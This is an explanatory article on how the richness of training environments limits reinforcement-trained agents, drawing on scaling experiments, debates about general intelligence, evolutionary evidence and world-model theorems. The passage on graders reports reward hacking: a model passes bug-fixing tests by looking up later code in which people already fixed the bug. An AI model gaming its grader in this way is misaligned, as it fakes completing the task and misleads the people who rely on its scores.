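# How the Richness of Training Environments Limits What Reinforcement-Trained Agents Can Learn

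## Training environments and what makes one rich

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score, called the reward. It differs from supervised learning, in which people give a program examples with the right answers attached. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs to play Go and StarCraft II and to control robots, and AI companies now use it to make language models better at mathematics, programming and office work.

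A reinforcement-trained agent learns by trial and error in a training environment, such as a board game, a physics simulation, a copy of a shopping website or a folder of software with a bug in it. It learns from its own actions and what follows them, so it gets no experience of anything the environment lacks. Researchers disagree about how much this limits what an agent can learn, compared with computing power or the learning algorithm. The answer matters for predicting how fast AI will improve and what goals trained agents will end up with.

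### The loop of action and feedback

A robot that delivers parcels in a simulated office building gets an observation at each step, such as a camera image. Its *policy*, the learned rule that turns observations into actions, picks an action, such as rolling forward, turning, pressing the lift button or putting the parcel down. The simulator then works out what happens next and returns a new observation. In the notation of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent keeps an internal state z_t, a kind of memory, and chooses the action a_t = π(z_t), where π is the policy. It then receives the observation o_{t+1} and updates its memory using the old memory, the action and the new observation. The robot can't see through walls, so it has to remember which corridors it has already searched, while a Go player needs less memory because it sees the whole board.

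Reward is a number the agent receives as it acts. Suppose the robot gets 1 when the parcel reaches the right desk and 0 otherwise. A learning algorithm runs many attempts, adds up the reward in each, and changes the policy (in practice, the numerical weights of a neural network) so that actions from high-scoring attempts become more probable. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 2,000 papers, calls a reward like this sparse. A dense reward would give the robot a little for every metre it moved nearer to the desk. That would make it easier to work out which of several hundred actions helped, but it would also reward the robot for getting close to the desk on the wrong side of a wall.

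### Attempts, tasks and environments

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as an executable set of rules. The rules determine which actions are available, how the world changes in response, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. Each task belongs to an environment and consists of a goal, any constraints, a starting situation and a check for success. A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task.

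A training budget can therefore go toward more attempts, more tasks or more environments. With more attempts, the robot makes the same delivery to the same desk another thousand times. With more tasks, it delivers to other desks in the same building, collects parcels, or carries two at once. With more environments, it also works in a building where doors need a badge, with a gripper instead of a tray, or on floors where its wheels slip. Zhang and colleagues count two environments as different only if some way of acting produces different observations or feedback in one than in the other. By this test, rewriting the simulator in another programming language does not create a different environment.

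Definitions of an environment vary. Luo and colleagues include only the states, the actions and the rules by which states change, and treat the reward as part of the task. The same maze can then be used for different tasks, such as finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding traps. People in industry use the word even more loosely. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and environment start-ups for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI in January 2026. They note that some people call a single software container with one task an environment, while others use the word for a whole collection of containers, so two companies' counts of environments may not be comparable.

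The distinction would be pedantic if all three purchases did the same good. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured them separately. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on mathematics and coding problems, and increased one quantity at a time, up to 32-fold. Their measure of failure was L = −log p, where p is the success rate on a separate set of problems, and they fitted the curve

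L = K · D^(−α) + L∞

where D is the quantity in question, K a constant and L∞ the failure that no amount of it would remove. The exponent α came out at 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for repeated attempts. In plainer terms, doubling the environments removed about 25% of the removable failure, doubling the tasks 16%, and doubling the attempts 7%. With few environments, extra tasks gained almost nothing. Two runs with the same total computation, split differently, ended 14 percentage points apart in success rate.

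In the mathematics and coding experiment, a "new environment" was a fairly modest change, such as replacing a Python tool that forgets variables between calls with one that remembers them. In other domains, He and colleagues separated structural changes like this from new worlds, meaning a different code repository, app or website. New worlds had an exponent of 0.44, and new structure had 0.28, about the same as new tasks. New content under unchanged rules had only 0.07. A new floor plan for the robot, with the same doors, lifts and sensors, would probably count as new content. A generated instance of an environment like this is called a *level*. New floor plans may matter more for a robot learning from scratch, since the experiments used language models that already knew a lot. The models were also small, at 4 to 14 billion parameters, and He and colleagues stand by the order of the exponents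 but not their exact values.

Adding environments is not always the right choice. Zhang and colleagues largely agree with critics who say that an agent working under one stable set of rules may learn most of what it needs from more tasks. For example, a delivery robot that will only ever work in one building should practise deliveries in that building.

### What "rich" can mean

People call an environment rich for at least six different reasons, and it can have one of these properties without the others.

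Variety is the number of different environments, tasks or levels that the agent meets, and the figure depends on what one counts. For example, He et al. had a pool of 128 software-engineering environments, which came from only 11 code repositories.

Environments also differ in how much the agent has to take in at each step. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measures this for language-model agents as the average length of the text that describes the current situation. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box around a grid, averaged 3,114 characters, while ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, averaged 1,572. Character count is a crude measure, since a wordier description of the same kitchen could double the count without adding information. It works here only because all the environments in the comparison describe things tersely.

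Liu and colleagues also measured planning length as the average number of steps per attempt, which was 44.0 in Sokoban and 33.9 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A Sokoban agent has to look ahead because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, whereas a WebShop agent can mostly go through the products until one matches. But the researchers stopped every attempt at 50 steps and counted each failure as 50, so a high average can mean that solutions are long or just that the agent often fails.

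Fidelity is how closely a simulated environment behaves like the real one it stands for. Barber and Denain put the price of a website replica at about $20,000, and that of a high-quality replica of a complex product, such as the office chat program Slack, at around $300,000. One Slack replica therefore costs about as much as fifteen website replicas, so on a fixed budget, higher fidelity means less variety. Whether it is worth the money depends on the purpose. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, training on the abstract Sokoban preserved a model's abilities in other environments better than training on the more realistic ALFWorld did. But the experiments compared only four environments, and the result may not apply to an agent that will be used mainly in Slack.

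A process is open-ended if it keeps producing tasks that are new and still learnable. Many generators run out of new tasks. The one that He and colleagues used for mathematics and coding could make 384 structurally different environments, after which it could only repeat structures. TaskCraft, which Zhang and colleagues give as an example of task generation, is closer to open-ended because its users can increase the depth and breadth of the tasks it composes. They can always make a harder task, though a given agent may not be able to learn from it.

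Even a varied, detailed and faithful environment will train the wrong behavior if it scores attempts wrongly. The *grader* is the program, model or person that scores an attempt. In a common kind of task, a model is given a code repository with a bug in it, and the grader then runs a set of tests. One of the people Barber and Denain interviewed warned that a model may pass by looking up later versions of the same code, in which human programmers have already fixed the bug. Training with such a grader will teach the agent to look up the answer. Getting a high score without doing what the task's makers intended is called *reward hacking*, and interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important mark of quality.

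### How an environment limits learning

Suppose the delivery robot finishes training and then fails in a real building. The training environment could have caused this failure in three ways, and each requires a different fix.

If a simulated building has no glass doors, a robot trained only there can't learn that it may see through something and still be unable to pass through it. Running the simulation longer won't help, because every extra attempt takes place in the same building, so someone has to add glass doors.

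A training environment can also contain information that the robot doesn't need. Suppose every door in the simulation has a room number, but all the parcels go to the last room on the left. A robot that reads the numbers earns the same reward as one that always drives to the end of the corridor, so the training doesn't favour reading. Driving to the end of the corridor is probably also easier to learn. Sharper door numbers or a better camera would make the environment more detailed without fixing this problem. The tasks have to change so that parcels go to different rooms and only a robot that reads the numbers scores well.

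Even when the tasks demand the skill, the robot may never succeed at them. To deliver a parcel to a locked office, for example, it might have to fetch a badge from reception, take the lift to the fifth floor and hold the badge to a reader, with a reward only on delivery. If this takes 30 correct actions in a row, and the robot starts out choosing at random among four actions at each step, it will succeed about once in 4^30 attempts, or once in a billion billion. Until then every attempt scores zero, so the learning algorithm has no basis for preferring one attempt over another. More computing power would help in principle, unlike in the case of the glass doors, but nobody has that much of it. It is more practical to start the robot outside the office with the badge already in its gripper and gradually move the starting point back, to give a small reward for picking up the badge, or to show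 the robot some successful deliveries.

Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, but its success rate stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning. They then trained it to imitate expert demonstrations, which raised its success rate to 18%, and further reinforcement learning added another 20 percentage points.

### What pretraining changes

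The robot in these examples knows nothing at the start, but many of the agents that AI companies now train begin as language models. Before reinforcement learning, these models go through *pretraining*, in which a network processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each next fragment of a word from the ones before it. To predict well, it has to learn a good deal about whatever the text describes, from grammar to programming to how office buildings work. A robot controlled by such a model would start with some knowledge of glass doors. It would probably look at the room numbers without being rewarded for it, since people find rooms that way, and it might go to reception for a badge on its first attempt. Pretraining therefore loosens all three limits, even though the simulated building is no richer.

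Knowledge from outside the environment can also be wrong for it. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a Gemini model that, while playing a Pokémon game, spent many hours looking for TEA, an item that exists only in remakes of the game. A second run began with an instruction to the model to disregard what it knew about the game.

Pretraining also makes the evidence harder to interpret. When a language model improves in an environment, it may have learned something new or only become more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the outcome depends on two facts about the model before reinforcement training: whether it ever produces a complete solution in a feasible number of tries, and whether it can carry out each step separately. A model that can do both mostly turns rare successes into common ones. A model that can do the steps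 but rarely combines them may learn the combination, or it may get stuck like the robot at the locked office. A model that can't do the steps probably needs some other training first. Qu tested this on artificial tasks with three small language models. Models that had mastered every step still failed to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training, but a modest amount of supervised practice at combining steps was enough for reinforcement learning to produce large gains.

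*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning added abilities the original model had not shown in 128 attempts, but only when pretraining had not already covered the task heavily and the training tasks were at the edge of what the model could do. If these results hold outside controlled experiments, an environment's richness depends partly on the agent. The same environment can teach one model a great deal but be useless to a weaker model that never succeeds in it or a stronger one that always does.

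AI companies are betting heavily on environments. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described their bet that training on millions of checkable tasks across thousands of environments will produce general problem-solving ability. Patel called this an open empirical question. The doubtful cases include winning an election or building up a company, where the result takes months or years and nobody can rerun the attempt a thousand times in a simulator. Barber and Denain call the creation of environments and tasks a key bottleneck, yet expect companies to go on spending far more on computing power. It is unclear whether environments or computing power limits general ability. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had earlier framed the disagreement as two hypotheses, one that many environments would produce general intelligence given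 enough computing power, and the other that very few would.

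## Evidence from evolution and from game-playing programs

In 2020, Ngo proposed two hypotheses about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks. The *easy paths* hypothesis is that many training environments would produce AGI, and the *hard paths* hypothesis is that few would. If the hard paths hypothesis is right, an agent trained on even a large collection of separate tasks will usually learn only separate skills. Ngo was unsure which hypothesis is true, but he thought that people who forecast AI progress from computing power and algorithms should take hard paths more seriously.

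### Whether generality pays and whether training finds it

Training moves a network downhill in small steps across a landscape in which each point is one setting of the network's weights and the height is its error on the training tasks. Ngo asks how the error of general agents compares with that of other agents. If narrow agents make just as few errors, the training error doesn't favour general ones. He also asks whether small downhill steps lead to general agents. Suppose a delivery robot has memorised the corridors of its building. Learning to read floor plans might eventually make it faster, but if every small change in that direction makes it slower at first, training will probably leave it relying on memory. So the hard paths hypothesis could be true even if general intelligence were the best policy in nearly every environment.

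The answer also depends on the learner, since a perfect optimiser would find the lowest point on any landscape. Ngo assumed training methods similar to current ones and networks with few built-in assumptions about the world, so that the environment mostly determines what they learn. One commenter disputed this, expecting that some future design would learn to reason from the same text that existing networks had trained on without learning to reason. Ngo also expected more powerful networks, but he thought they would be more general-purpose too, so what they learned would depend even more on the environment.

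Richard Ngo worries about narrow skills because training scores an agent on particular tasks, and nobody has a principled way to reward it for doing well on tasks it hasn't met. In a 2022 interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he explained that an agent in a narrow domain can memorise rules of thumb, but that this stops working when the agent has to handle many environments, learn from very little data or carry out tasks that last for weeks. Regularisation techniques discourage memorising, but in 2020 Ngo thought little was understood about whether they could turn a hard path into an easy one.

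### Chess, Go and StarCraft

Many researchers once treated chess as a hallmark of intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaStar later reached top human levels at Go and StarCraft II, yet none of the three could do anything outside its game. Ngo thinks anyone who now claims that certain tasks will require general intelligence should ask how their position differs from that of the earlier researchers.

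Deep Blue is the weakest of these cases. Programmers wrote most of its chess knowledge by hand, so its success shows that chess doesn't require general intelligence but is little evidence of what a learner would gain from a chess environment. AlphaGo and AlphaStar did learn, but it is fairly clear that they stayed narrow because their games didn't reward broader knowledge. Understanding contract law, for example, would not help a Go program win. StarCraft II is far more detailed than Go, with hidden armies and thousands of decisions in a match, but it still has one set of rules and one goal. The two programs are good evidence that difficulty and detail are not enough to produce general intelligence, but poor evidence about environments with a great variety of tasks, because neither program was trained in one. Variety may matter more than the difficulty of any single task, since theorists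 have proved that even simple goals can force an agent to learn a world model.

The writer Gwern Branwen drew a different lesson from the same history. He doubted that many researchers would name a shortage of unsolved environments as their biggest problem. Nobody had failed to solve Go for lack of a good simulator. Programs had trouble with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very rare, and hundreds of extra Atari games would not have fixed that. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had not gone through all of its training text even once.

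Ngo replied that progress on existing benchmarks was the wrong test, because the question was whether better environments would bring AGI closer. He conceded that the case for environments as a current bottleneck was much weaker than the case for the coming decades. He then asked what would happen if the field suddenly had 10,000 times the computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future. If people wouldn't know what to train on, he argued, environments would become the bottleneck unless someone worked on them in the meantime. Branwen seems to have been right about 2020. Barber and Denain's description of environments as a key bottleneck in 2026 fits Ngo's expectation better, although the companies in question are training language models rather than agents that start from nothing.

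### What human evolution proves

Humans evolved general intelligence in an environment that nobody designed, so at least one environment can produce it. This is much weaker evidence of how common such environments are, because only generally intelligent creatures ask the question, and all of them will find that their ancestors' environment was good enough.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, illustrate this selection effect with two scenarios. In one, human-level intelligence develops on most planets that have life. In the other, it develops on only one in 10^1000 such planets. In both scenarios, every civilisation will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet.

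Whether this makes human existence worthless as evidence depends on an unsettled question in probability theory. Suppose ten people exist if a fair coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, in rooms numbered from one. One of them learns that their room is among the first ten. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who exist. A low room number is certain after heads and has a 1% chance after tails, so the probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 100/101. The *self-indication assumption* adds that people should favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they imply. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before anyone looks at a number, and learning the low number then brings the odds back to even.

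The self-sampling assumption gives no reason to prefer either easy or hard evolution of intelligence, because in both scenarios all evolved civilisations come from planets where intelligence evolved. The self-indication assumption favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10^1000, which would outweigh biological evidence of a trillion trillion to one against it. The same assumption implies with certainty that infinitely many observers like us exist, provided one gives the idea any initial chance. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will find such conclusions objectionable, and for those people the useful evidence has to come from outside the human lineage.

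### Crows, octopuses and the gap to humans

Observers will always find that evolution produced them, but that doesn't guarantee they will find other intelligent animals, such as crows. Octopuses use tools and communicate by sight, though their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. A crow called Betty, with no training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and the perception of time, describes tests in which cuttlefish learn that the same cue means different things in different settings. When they later see identical cues, they can choose correctly only by remembering where and how they learned each meaning.

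Learning from reward and punishment is a biological counterpart to reinforcement learning. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2018) notes in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* that experimenters have found this kind of learning in bees, crabs and crickets but have not reported it in spiders or worms. This patchy distribution suggests that it evolved several times, although some gaps may exist only because nobody ran the right experiment.

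Evolution seems to produce a fair amount of intelligence easily, at least once nervous systems exist. The qualification matters because all these animals may have inherited their nervous systems from the same lucky ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom add that a crow's or an octopus's brain may work in a way that evolution can't extend to human level, just as engineers can't easily adapt a chess program to other work. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticises the idea that distant lineages arrived at the same general intelligence.

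The step from crows or apes to humans is the hardest to judge, because only one surviving species has taken it. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed a model in which evolution has to pass a few "hard steps", each so improbable that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets that pass all *n* steps within a habitable lifetime *t*, the last one comes on average at

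*t* · *n* / (*n* + 1).

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, puts the arrival of humans about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable lifetime, which implies four hard steps. Allowing about 1.5 billion years for slow changes such as the build-up of oxygen reduces the number to between two and three. One of these steps is the combination of traits that separates humans from other animals. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years, yet only one did.

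Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suspect that there were no hard steps and that humans appeared late because the planet took billions of years to become habitable for them. Several related species may have evolved humanlike intelligence before our ancestors drove the others to extinction, though researchers still debate whether that happened to the Neanderthals. Neither side claims to have refuted the other. If Watson is right, an environment that reliably produces crows will rarely produce anything like a human, which would favour hard paths.

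### Giving other animals human-sized brains

Ngo addressed the same gap with a thought experiment. An animal species is given as many neurons as a human has, but its brain keeps its present size and weight and needs no energy. Its body is also fixed, so only the brain can evolve, and the species is left for a hundred million years without human interference. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should reach it under these conditions.

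Ngo expected nearly all of these animals to gain some new narrow abilities, but most never to do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Many animals are too solitary to gain much from better communication. Others can't handle complex tools, or would soon exploit other animals so well that more intelligence would help them little. Humans had large groups, cooked meat, long childhoods, nimble fingers and voices capable of speech, and perhaps they needed most of these together.

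Nobody can run the experiment that would test this guess, and selection effects weaken it further. Chimpanzees share most of our history, so their result would be closely tied to ours. Even elephants share some of it, including sexual selection, which could be essential to general intelligence and which a simulated environment might lack. *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* points to learning and memory in relatively non-social cephalopods, so group life can't be necessary for everything we would call intelligent, though it might be necessary for language.

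Biologists have a more general account of when intelligence pays. Godfrey-Smith (1996), in *Naturalism and teleology*, proposed the environmental complexity thesis, which holds that cognition exists to help an agent deal with a complex environment. In 2024 Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, built a mathematical model of the first step, in which an animal starts to use information at all. Their example is a jellyfish that can either swim fast all the time or flee only when it senses a predator. They measure complexity as

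γ = *c*_f (1 − *p*) / (*c*_m *p*)

where *p* is the probability that a predator is present, *c*_f the cost of fleeing for nothing and *c*_m the cost of missing a predator. Complexity is high when both kinds of mistake are about equally expensive overall.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that predators are present 10% of the time, and that the penalty is 100 for missing one and 5 for fleeing needlessly, so γ is 0.45. A jellyfish that always flees has an average penalty of 4.5. A poor sensor that errs 31% of the time in each direction lowers this only to 4.47, so it is hardly worth having. If the jellyfish flees at fainter signals, with 50% false alarms and 16% missed predators, the average falls to 3.84, and the sensor is worth having unless it uses too much energy. If the penalty for fleeing needlessly is only 1, always fleeing averages 0.9 and is better than fleeing at those fainter signals,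 which averages 2.04.

The two cases have equally many predators and equally good signals, but differ in how much the jellyfish gains by acting differently in different situations. An elephant can likewise live in an intricate forest where nothing rewards abstract reasoning. Still, the model covers a jellyfish's first sensor, which is a long way from general intelligence, and *The animal sensorimotor organization* argues that environmental complexity isn't enough to explain even the origin of animal cognition.

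AI designers don't have to copy the environments in which humans evolved. Shulman and Bostrom think the best environment for evolving intelligence would probably be quite unlike our ancestors' and would reward abstract reasoning directly. Recreating evolution neuron by neuron, however, would take far more computing power than anyone has. Ngo was less confident that designers would know which features to include. Flexible tool use might be one, and even the best video games of the time came nowhere near supporting it.

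### Text as a shortcut

Language poses a chicken-and-egg problem for evolution, because speaking is useful only if others can understand, and understanding is useful only if others speak. One commenter pointed out that an AI trained on human text doesn't face this problem, and Ngo amended his argument accordingly.

GPT-3 had just shown how much a system could learn from text alone. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had expected AGI later than many colleagues did, partly because he found it plausible that reaching it would be hard. GPT-3's generality made him think it more likely that designing the environment would not be too hard, and he moved his forecast earlier. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that environments mattered less than he had thought. But he also compared it with Deep Blue and AlphaGo, because all three did very well at their tasks but arguably could not reason. He found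 it plausible that training on text alone would level off before it produced a system that could reason, while Shah did not rule out that larger models would be able to.

Language models now work through long problems in mathematics and programming, so the doubt about whether they could reason has not held up well. Whether training on text alone would have been enough is harder to settle, because companies built these models by adding reinforcement learning. Ngo himself had suggested something similar in 2020, when he proposed marking which passages in GPT-3's training text were good reasoning and which were not.

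The success of pretraining gives easy paths some support, since nobody wrote the internet to train an AI. But text is unusual training material because generally intelligent people wrote it, about almost everything they do. Neither Atari games nor the African savannah contained anything like it. Text could work this well even if agents that start from nothing get stuck in nearly every environment. Pretraining gives an agent a starting point from which useful skills are easy to reach. This would also explain why *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* found that reinforcement learning added new abilities only at the edge of what a model could already do. Pretraining therefore weakens hard paths more as a reason to expect slow progress than as a claim about environments in general.

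### The limits of case histories

A single case can refute a sweeping claim. AlphaGo showed that mastering Go doesn't require general intelligence, and humans show that at least one environment can produce it. But we can't use these cases to estimate how many environments would produce general intelligence, because they aren't a random sample of the possible ones. We also can't isolate the effect of the environment, because a human, an elephant and AlphaGo also differ in their bodies, how they learn and the amount of experience that shaped them.

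Browne's *The Evolution of the Human Mind* opens by quoting a sceptic who thought a chapter on what is actually known about the evolution of human cognition could end after one sentence. That judgement is harsh, but the evidence is limited because behaviour leaves hardly any fossils. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* therefore suggests studying artificial minds alongside living ones. An experimenter can train an agent again from the start, keeping the network and the amount of training the same and changing only the environment.

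## Mathematical results on what an environment can teach

A proof covers every agent that meets its assumptions, so it doesn't rely on generalising from a few cases such as humans, elephants and AlphaGo. But it usually describes a world much simpler than the real one. Several proofs link what an agent can do to what it must have learned about its environment.

### Why long goals require a world model

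A *world model* is an agent's prediction of how its actions will change the world. Some agents have an explicit one, such as a separate network that predicts the next observation. Others map observations directly to actions, and researchers have long disagreed about whether such agents could become generally capable. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that they could, because the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that reliably achieves a wide range of goals that take many steps must have learned a world model, whether or not its designers built one in.

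The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state at every step, the probabilities of different outcomes never change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. For the delivery robot, this would mean seeing through walls, using lifts that never wear out, and being able to recover from any fall down the stairs.

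The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or to take a certain action there, either immediately or eventually. A goal of *depth* n is a sequence of n of these in a fixed order. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might meet its goal either by carrying out a series of repair steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. An agent has a *failure rate* of d if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − d times that of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with d = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

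Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state has a given result, for example that pressing a worn lift button calls the lift. Richens and colleagues showed how to calculate an estimate P̂ from nothing but the agent's choices, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

The calculation works for every state, action and result, so the agent's choices contain enough information to simulate the whole environment approximately.

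The proof gets this information by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose the robot must first turn left or right, then press the lift button 25 times. If it turns left, it succeeds if the button works at most k times. If it turns right, it succeeds if the button works more than k times. The turn only commits the robot to one of these outcomes, so a competent robot has to choose the likelier one. If the button works half the time, the robot should turn right when k is 3 and left when k is 20. An experimenter can raise k one step at a time and note the value at which the robot switches from right to left. That value is close to the typical number of successes, 25P, so dividing it by 25 gives an estimate of P.

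An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late. With d = 0.1, it may choose the worse bet only if that bet is at least 90% as likely to succeed as the better one. When k is 11, "at most 11" wins 34.5% of the time and "more than 11" wins 65.5%, so the robot must turn right. When k is 13, the percentages are reversed and it must turn left. The switch therefore comes at 12 or 13, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52.

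The general formula guarantees much less than this, because it has to hold for all values of P, n and d. Each press adds two steps to the goal (getting to the button and pressing it, then getting the required result) and the opening turn adds one, so 25 presses make a goal of depth 51. With d = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Goal depth n | Tries | Largest error if P = 0.5 | Largest error if P = 0.01 |
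| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.074 |
| 51 | 25 | 0.105 | 0.021 |
| 5001 | 2500 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

At depth 5 the guarantee is almost useless, since an estimate based on the agent's choices could be as low as 13% for a button that works half the time. Reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times the depth. Depth can also make up for unreliability, so an agent with a failure rate of 90% at depth 5001 would still have a model accurate to about 0.03.

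The theorem's guarantee is weakest for rare events, including the accidents that people may care about most. If a lift jams on one trip in a hundred, the permitted error at depth 51 is twice the probability of a jam, so the guarantee doesn't rule out an agent that treats jams as impossible.

### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no world model if all its goals are about what happens right after its first action. Suppose two buttons are equally likely to call the lift. Pressing either one is then the best choice, whether the probability is 1% or 99%, so the probability can't be inferred from the agent's choice. More generally, an agent with immediate goals has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is.

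This suggests a reason to train agents on long tasks, since an agent can master short ones while knowing much less. Longer tasks only help in this way if success depends on comparing different courses of action, as it does in the either-or goals. For example, a robot that has to press the same reliable button 500 times learns little after the first press.

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 with the least experience to 0.034 with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply, but the method still worked. The agents were built with explicit world models, so the experiment shows that one can recover a model from an agent's choices,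 but doesn't test whether an agent without a built-in model would develop one.

The theorem shows only that an agent's policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses this information to plan. It also doesn't show which goals training would instil, because the agent receives its goals from outside. Other theorems, about proxy goals, address that question.

### Why coping with change requires a causal model

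An agent may also have to pursue a familiar goal in an environment that has changed. Suppose the delivery robot must decide whether to take a parcel to reception or leave it in the mailroom. It can see from the street whether the lobby lights are on, and in training, someone was nearly always at the desk when they were. Then the building manager puts the lights on a timer. If the receptionist used to switch them on, they no longer indicate whether anyone is at the desk. If the receptionist comes down whenever the lights are on, they are still a good sign that someone is there. Both explanations fit the training data equally well, but they lead to different decisions after the change.

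Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent which keeps making good decisions after a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate model of what causes what and how strongly. Their method, which resembles the one with the lift button, is to mix two changes in varying proportions, find the mixture at which the agent's decision flips, and calculate the causal probabilities from that. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall. They also showed the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient for finding good decisions after the changes.

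This theorem covers only a single decision that doesn't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis or a forecast, which excludes most of what a robot does. The agent must know which change has taken place, and anyone who wants to recover the model must know how the agent's decisions turn into reward. Each change must also act on a variable without depending on the other variables, like a timer that switches on the lights regardless of who is in the building.

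Richens and colleagues combined the two theorems and concluded that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in one environment. The delivery robot can plan for any goal if it knows how often lights and receptionists occur together after each of its actions. It needs to know which causes the other only when someone changes the wiring. This conclusion is consistent with the finding of He and colleagues that extra environments helped language models more than extra tasks did, although the researchers did not look for causal models.

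### What the theorems imply about training

Both theorems start from a capable agent and conclude that it has knowledge. They therefore limit an agent's ability by what it can learn about the world, but they don't show that a particular training environment will teach it. A robot that can achieve every long goal in a simulated building must have an accurate model of that building. If the building has no glass doors, neither does the model. (Other theorems bound how much reward an agent loses when its simulator is slightly wrong.)

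Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to generalise widely in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world. Where nobody can learn such a model in advance, agents will have to learn during deployment, and they can't do that faster than the world responds to their actions. The argument is sound for an agent that has to be competent at every goal in a broad class. An agent that is useful at many jobs but hopeless at others could work with a less complete model, and most people and companies would probably be happy to use it.

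The theorems also bear on Ngo's question of how many environments would produce general intelligence. The proof requires an agent to be competent at only a small set of simple either-or goals. Richens and colleagues infer that some sets of simple tasks require knowledge that is, in principle, enough for any other task in the same environment. They add that an animal that had to get such choices right the first time, because a mistake could kill it, would need a world model even without a complicated social life.

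This gives some support to easy paths, but it addresses only half of Ngo's question. It shows that a world model would be useful in many environments, but not whether evolution or training would find one through small improvements. The model also covers only one environment, so a crow that knew its forest perfectly would still know no algebra.

### Why finitely many levels leave an agent uncertain

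Even if an environment contains everything an agent needs to learn, an agent that trains on a limited number of levels may not learn it. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, illustrate this with a robot that feeds otters. In every zoo, a hand-drawn map shows where the otters live. The robot can follow the map or peek through the enclosure windows, which finds the otters 95% of the time. After enough practice, it reads the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map over peeking. In a new zoo, it may misread the map one time in five, which would make peeking the better choice. The new map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot has seen too few maps to read it reliably.

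To state this exactly, let D be everything the agent experienced in its training levels. Many possible worlds M are consistent with D, for example worlds in which a squiggle on a map means water and worlds in which it means a fence. If J_M(π) is the total reward that policy π would earn in world M, then the reward to expect in new levels is

J(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ]

which is the average over all these worlds, weighted by how probable each is given D. The agent therefore faces a problem with a hidden part, namely which world it is in, even when it can see everything in the level. Ghosh and colleagues call this an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters, and "epistemic" means that the cause is the agent's ignorance, not an obstructed view.

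Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy that does best in the training levels, which can be a poor policy under this kind of uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues had an agent identify items of clothing in pictures. The agent lost one point for each wrong answer and then tried again with the same picture. A standard algorithm learned to keep giving the same answer for a given picture. That worked for the training pictures, where the first answer was right, but on new pictures the agent kept repeating its mistakes.

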